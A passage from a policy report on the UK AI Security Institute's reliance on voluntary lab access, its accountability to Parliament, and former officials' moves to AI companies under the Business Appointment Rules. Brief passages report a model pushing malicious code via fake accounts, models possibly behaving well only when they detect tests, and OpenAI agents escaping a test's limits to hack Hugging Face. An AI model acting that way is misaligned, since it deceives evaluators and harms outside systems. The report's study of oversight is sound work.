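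The two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or greater awareness of being tested. The difference matters commercially because customers would benefit from better training, but a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could still misbehave in ordinary use. AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so it had reason not to give Anthropic full credit for the improvement.

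The publicly funded institute does not look captured by Anthropic, since it publicly disagreed with the company, on which it depends, less than two weeks after Washington lifted its block. But the two coordinated their publications, and outsiders cannot tell whether they also agreed to leave anything out. Anthropic is also the lab with the fewest known ties to the institute's early leaders, so an equally detailed report on an OpenAI or Google DeepMind model would be a harder test of whether staff favour their former employers.

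### How goodwill creates dependence

The institute could have become quite deferential to the companies after a few years of trying to keep its access to their models, even if nobody there had ever worked for a lab, owned shares in one, or had any other conflict of interest to declare. Say a company lends it a new model ten days before release, and the testers find an embarrassing flaw. If the institute publishes the flaw immediately, the company may allow only three days next time, or refuse altogether. A director who cared only about public safety could reasonably decide to warn the company in private and publish a milder account later, since ten days with the next model might prevent more harm than one blunt report.

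The companies also have reasons to cooperate. They get free testing from people with access to secret information about weapons, and they can tell customers and ministers that a government body has examined their models. Refusing might also persuade Parliament to pass a law. But the threat of a law weakens each year ministers promise one without introducing it, and a voluntary system that seems to work gives ministers an excuse to wait longer.

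Former lab employees could make this dependence better or worse. A former OpenAI employee may be too ready to believe the company's explanation for a delay, or may know at once that it is nonsense. Hiring fewer former lab employees would not give the institute the power to demand access to models. Even with a legal right to that access, a tester who hopes to return to a lab would still have a conflict of interest, which is why regulators with strong powers still need rules on such conflicts.

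### Can a body built on trust support regulation?

The Business and Trade Committee spent almost two months in 2026 trying to arrange a meeting with the institute for an inquiry into AI and work. When the institute finally replied, it proposed a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote to Henry de Zoete on 7 September that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", and asked for a reply by 15 September. Neither a reply nor a record of a meeting appears to be public.

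The delay reflects badly on the institute's accountability but is weak evidence of capture, because the inquiry was about jobs and business and nothing suggests that a company wanted to prevent the meeting. That summer the institute was moving to the Cabinet Office and dealing with its own security incident, but these at best partly excuse the delay, since arranging a meeting takes very little work. The institute also declined *Scientific American*'s requests for an interview about the incident, so the public had to rely on its written account.

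The Commons science committee raised a more basic problem that week. In July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough and what companies had to report after such an incident.

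Ministers had been avoiding that question for over a year. In July 2025 an MP asked whether they would give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and did not commit to any new powers, according to the UK Parliament record. When peers asked about binding functions that October, Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer. Regulating AI at the point of use does not help with a model that becomes dangerous during testing, before it has any customers, though it makes sense for products such as a hospital's diagnostic software.

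In October 2026 Narayan prepared to argue that the labs could not be left to regulate themselves, according to Butcher. The legal changes he planned to announce would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power networks, but would not require AI developers to give the institute their models.

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. Companies may be more candid with scientists who cannot punish them. If the institute's findings could lead directly to a fine or a ban, a company's lawyers would have good reason to limit what the testers saw. The institute can still pass on what it learns, and a government witness told a parliamentary committee that the institute often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator. But a regulator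 that relied on the institute's evidence would know the least about the most uncooperative companies.

One way round this would be to give a separate regulator the power to require tests and have the institute carry them out. The regulator would also decide whether to penalise a company. The institute would lose some of the companies' trust, but it would need less of it because its scientists would no longer have to bargain for access.

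Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making the institute less reliant on early access. They want it to do more research that neither superpower controls, such as research into how to verify what AI developers are doing, and to help build a British industry of independent AI testers. The institute would help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body would certify the firms that met them. This would spread the work more widely, but two of the firms they mention, Apollo Research and Faculty, were among the taskforce's partners in 2023. If the institute helped write the rules for certifying its former contractors, it would have new conflicts of interest to manage.

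## Where the recruits and advisers went next

Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic in 2025. Matt Clifford, former vice-chair of the institute's advisory board, took a full-time job at Anthropic a year later. The senior researchers whose next moves are known went to universities, a think tank and a new nonprofit. Government rules on jobs taken after leaving public service covered Sunak and the researchers, but apparently not Clifford, although his new job involved dealing with governments.

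### The Business Appointment Rules

The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* are meant to stop officials from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there, and from exploiting old contacts or secret information after they leave. They are also meant to stop the new employer from gaining an unfair advantage by hiring someone who knows about unannounced policies or a competitor's business. But the government also regards movement between the civil service and other sectors as in the public interest, so the rules mostly delay moves, by up to two years, or attach conditions to them.

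The rules apply to all civil servants, including those on fixed-term contracts, which the institute used for many technical staff. Leavers' obligations depend on their rank.

| Rank on leaving | How long the rules apply | Which jobs need approval | Who decides | What the public normally learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretary or director general | Two years | All | Prime Minister, on the Civil Service Commission's advice | The advice |
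| Director or deputy director | Two years | Those with a specified link to the official's work | Department | A summary |
| Below the senior civil service | Usually one year | Those with a specified link to the official's work | Department | Nothing |

Permanent secretaries must also wait at least three months before starting an outside job. They and directors general normally may not lobby the government on behalf of a new employer for two years after leaving. Departments can impose similar bans on more junior staff.

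Testers who wanted to join a frontier lab would nearly always need approval. They must apply for it if they have had official dealings with the new employer in the previous two years, or if they have had access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Someone who had tested only OpenAI's models would therefore need approval to join either OpenAI or Anthropic.

Suppose a tester earning £145,000, the institute's top technical salary in 2026, has to wait six months. The department should first look for other work the tester could do. If it finds none and agrees to pay compensation at the full salary, the delay costs £72,500. This could be good value, because much of what a tester knows about an unreleased model stops being useful once the company launches it. Knowledge of how the institute designs its tests stays useful for longer, and a lab could misuse it to train models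 to pass those tests.

### Advice without much power behind it

Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised former ministers and the most senior officials on new jobs. Its closing notice (ACOBA, 2025) directed ministers to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards and officials to the Civil Service Commission from 13 October. The Commission, which had also approved the institute's hiring exceptions, advises only on directors general and above. Its *Advising on exits* (2025) explains that departments handle the "vast majority" of applications themselves.

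ACOBA's advice had no basis in law, according to the Institute for Government's *Jobs after government*. If someone ignored the advice, the committee could only report the facts to Cabinet Office ministers and leave them to act. Its former chair, Lord Pickles, called it "toothless". The government closed ACOBA without changing the rules, though it asked the Commission to review the rules for officials. Civil Service World's *Reforms alone not enough, warns final Acoba chair* (2025) reported that Isabel Doverty, the last chair, warned on her final day that the reforms needed to go further.

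Sunak's government promised to make the rules clear in civil servants' contracts, which might have helped departments enforce them, but Labour has not said whether it made the change. For now, the rules depend heavily on fear of embarrassment. A former prime minister has a reputation to protect, and a company that wants government business has reason to comply. A junior researcher who moves to California has less to lose, and the public would probably never hear about a breach.

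### Matt Clifford joins Anthropic

Clifford worked for both Conservative and Labour governments. After representing Sunak at the Bletchley summit, he led the 2024 review that produced Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and in January 2025 he became Keir Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities. He left that job later that year but continued to chair the public research agency ARIA, as he had since 2022.

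On 2 September 2026 Clifford announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director of international affairs. The Stack reported that he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America, as part of a policy and global affairs team of 70. The job was full-time, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*, but he planned to keep chairing ARIA.

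Anthropic said Clifford would recuse himself from any ARIA business involving the company, under an arrangement that the agency and the business department had accepted. It added that ARIA's executives made the decisions on procurement and programme spending (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

That reasonably addresses the fear that Clifford would steer an ARIA contract to his employer. But a chair also influences an agency's strategy, and ARIA funds a lot of AI-related research. It could support a competitor, or a technology that Anthropic needed, without the company's name appearing in any board paper. Clifford would also have learned about promising research before the public did.

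Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September. She called the dual role a clear conflict of interest and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it. She also asked how the government would protect ARIA's independence and stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether ministers thought any conflict was too serious for recusal to solve.

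Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA three days later. He said he did not want his new job to become "a distraction" from the agency's work (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The *Guardian* reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out (cited in Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). The timing suggests that the pressure mattered, since he had spent at least a month arranging to do both jobs and gave one up within a week of the new job being announced.

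On the day Clifford resigned, Liam Byrne asked the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, to publish the department's assessment and advice. In his letter, the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne also asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy roles and large technology companies. He complained that the department had not told his committee about the resignation.

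### The government's answer

Chris McDonald, the science minister, replied to Onwurah on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed measures with the interim permanent secretary in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford had to stand aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and there were safeguards on the information he received as chair.

Clifford was to stay at ARIA until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor, and McDonald listed further restrictions for those two months:

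- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic.
- Clifford had to stay out of decisions on the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, even indirectly.
- He could not use his position to help Anthropic's fundraising or public profile.
- ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the measures.

McDonald gave Parliament these terms within three weeks of the job announcement, whereas DSIT had taken sixteen months to publish Hogarth's. But he described the August assessment without publishing it, and he did not answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is not enough. Oddly, a two-month handover needed stricter terms than the open-ended arrangement officials had accepted in August. Either the August terms were too weak or McDonald's summary left some of them out. McDonald asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's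 process.

McDonald did not mention a potentially more serious conflict. Clifford was still on the institute's advisory board in January 2026, according to ARIA's register. He had probably left by June, before he accepted the Anthropic job, but the government does not appear to have announced when he left. If he was still advising the institute while discussing a job with a company whose models it tested, he should have told the institute and stood aside immediately. The date those discussions began is not public.

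### Why the rules apparently missed him

MPs mostly asked whether Clifford could chair ARIA while working for Anthropic. His earlier work for Starmer raised the separate question of whether he should face limits on what he did for Anthropic.

According to DSIT, Clifford, like Hogarth, was a ministerial direct appointee and not a civil servant, so the Business Appointment Rules apparently didn't apply to him. Direct appointees have to follow the Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019), under which each public body should have its own rules on jobs taken after leaving. But the model contract in the UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026) has no clause on such jobs, only a lasting duty of confidentiality.

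Clifford's terms as Starmer's adviser went a little further. For ten weeks after the appointment ended, he had to stay out of investment decisions at Entrepreneur First, his venture capital company, and could not advise it or the AI companies in its portfolio, according to DSIT. He also agreed to discuss with the permanent secretary how any inside information might affect his future investments. Officials wrote these terms for his return to investing and included nothing about taking a job at a frontier lab. The ten weeks had ended long before he took one.

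If Clifford had been a senior civil servant and left when Jade Leung replaced him in August 2025, the Business Appointment Rules would have applied to him until August 2027. The department would have asked whether he had dealt with Anthropic or had access to policy that affected it. In February 2025, a month after his appointment, DSIT signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. There is no public evidence that Clifford worked on the agreement, but it concerned the subject he advised on. Because his new job covered relations with governments, an obvious condition would have been a ban on lobbying the British government until 2027, which would still have allowed him to deal with other governments, such as those of France or Japan.

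openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* argued that British start-ups would now have to compete against the country's best-connected AI lobbyist. Clifford's contacts are a fair reason for concern about his new job, but they are poor evidence of how he did his previous jobs.

### Rishi Sunak's conditions

Sunak had much more power over AI policy than Clifford, but his job at Anthropic was smaller and came with published limits. He told ACOBA that he would advise the company's leaders part-time on economics and geopolitics, and that the role would involve no contact with the British government. He would give his pay to The Richmond Project, a charity he had founded with his wife.

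ACOBA set out its conditions in September 2025 in *Business appointment application* (2025). Sunak could never use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the government for Anthropic, start any contact with it on the company's behalf or advise on bids for government work. He also could not advise on policies he had helped to decide if doing so could reasonably look like a conflict of interest. Anthropic agreed to the conditions in writing.

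ACOBA did not think the job could reasonably be seen as a reward for Sunak's decisions. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made about Anthropic specifically, and he said the company had first approached him after he stepped down as opposition leader. The committee was more worried about access, and thought any contact he initiated with the government for Anthropic would look like lobbying, particularly while countries were arguing over how to regulate AI.

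The two years began when Sunak left office in July 2024, so most of the conditions expired in July 2026, about ten months after the letter. A separate ban on paid lobbying by MPs would still limit him while he remained in Parliament. ACOBA's *Sunak, Rishi* shows that he also became a senior adviser to Microsoft.

ACOBA found it reassuring that Sunak had been out of office for 14 months and that the government had changed. Clifford had been out of Downing Street for about as long when he joined Anthropic, but Labour was still in power, his action plan was still government policy, and he still chaired a public agency. By the committee's reasoning, his move deserved at least as much scrutiny as Sunak's.

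Anthropic also hired Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, for a job in external affairs. He left Downing Street in May 2024 and started at the company a year later, according to ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025). None of the three men had held a job testing models. Anthropic presumably valued their understanding of politics and government more than any knowledge of the institute's tests, and recusing technical staff does not address that kind of influence.

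### The researchers and officials

Most of the other prominent figures stayed in public service or went to universities and nonprofits.

| Person | Role in 2023 or 2024 | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | Prime Minister | Part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board | Prime Minister's AI adviser, 2025; Anthropic, 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Member of the advisory board | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, 2024 |
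| David Krueger | Helped plan research before the summit | Academic work and advocacy |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | The taskforce's first AI researcher | Left the civil service in August 2024; next job unconfirmed |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Prime Minister's AI adviser, 2025; institute vice-chair and part-time Stanford fellow, 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director | Announced in May 2026 that he would leave to found an alignment nonprofit |
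| Ollie Ilott | Director | Interim director general for AI, 2025; head of the new AI Taskforce, 2026 |
| Henry de Zoete | Sunak's AI adviser | Director of the institute, August 2026 |

Christiano went from advising one government's testing body to a senior post in another's. The two institutes later tested models together. Their shared background in the safety community may have made cooperation easier, but it may also have made them less likely to question each other's assumptions.

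Leung gave up her full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office announced that she would become security adviser to the new AI Taskforce and vice-chair of the institute, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, a policy think tank. This combination could expose a weakness in the Business Appointment Rules, under which the two-year period starts from a person's last day of paid civil service employment. If her new government roles are not civil service jobs, her two years may already have started while she continues to learn sensitive information about frontier models.

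Irving's plans could also create a conflict of interest, although he is not going to a lab. The institute funds outside alignment research, and his nonprofit would be a natural applicant. He intends to keep advising the institute, so he should have no part in decisions about those grants.

Ilott rose within the civil service. As interim director general he was responsible for both the institute and the government's work on AI opportunities, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ollie Ilott*. In August 2026 he was put in charge of the AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Ilott and Leung, who had helped to build the institute, were now working on the government's wider AI strategy, so they were more likely to carry any assumptions they had formed at the institute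 into Whitehall than into a lab.

De Zoete went from advising a prime minister to running the institute, the reverse of Clifford's move. He had earlier founded the start-up Look After My Bills and helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. He replaced Adam Beaumont, who returned to GCHQ.

### What nine careers can show about 200 staff

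The table doesn't show what share of the institute's staff joined frontier labs. Two of the nine people in it went to work for Anthropic, but the nine include Sunak and Clifford, who were never on the institute's staff. The table includes only three members of the research leadership or early research team whose next moves are known (Krueger, Leung and Irving), and none of them went to a lab.

Three people are far too few to rule out the possibility that many departing researchers went to frontier labs. If 30 per cent of all leavers did, the chance that none of three picked at random did so would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Even if half did, the chance would be one in eight.

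These three are also not a random sample. Senior researchers can raise money for a nonprofit or get a fellowship more easily than a young engineer can, and the engineer may be on a two-year contract and need another job when it ends. Any such contract that began before December 2024 would have ended by now unless the institute extended it.

Many of the institute's technical staff are probably too junior for the department to publish anything about their next jobs. If a tester moved to OpenAI, the public would not normally learn whether the department had required a six-month delay or none. LinkedIn would show some of these moves, but not whether the department had imposed conditions.

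The Cabinet Office could publish how many technical staff leave each year, how many of them join frontier labs, and how many have to wait before starting. A high number joining labs would not prove that they had been lenient testers. Some might improve a company's safety work, and banning such moves would make it harder to recruit people who expect to return to the industry. But if many testers joined, without having to wait, companies they had recently examined, the department would struggle to defend how it used the rules.
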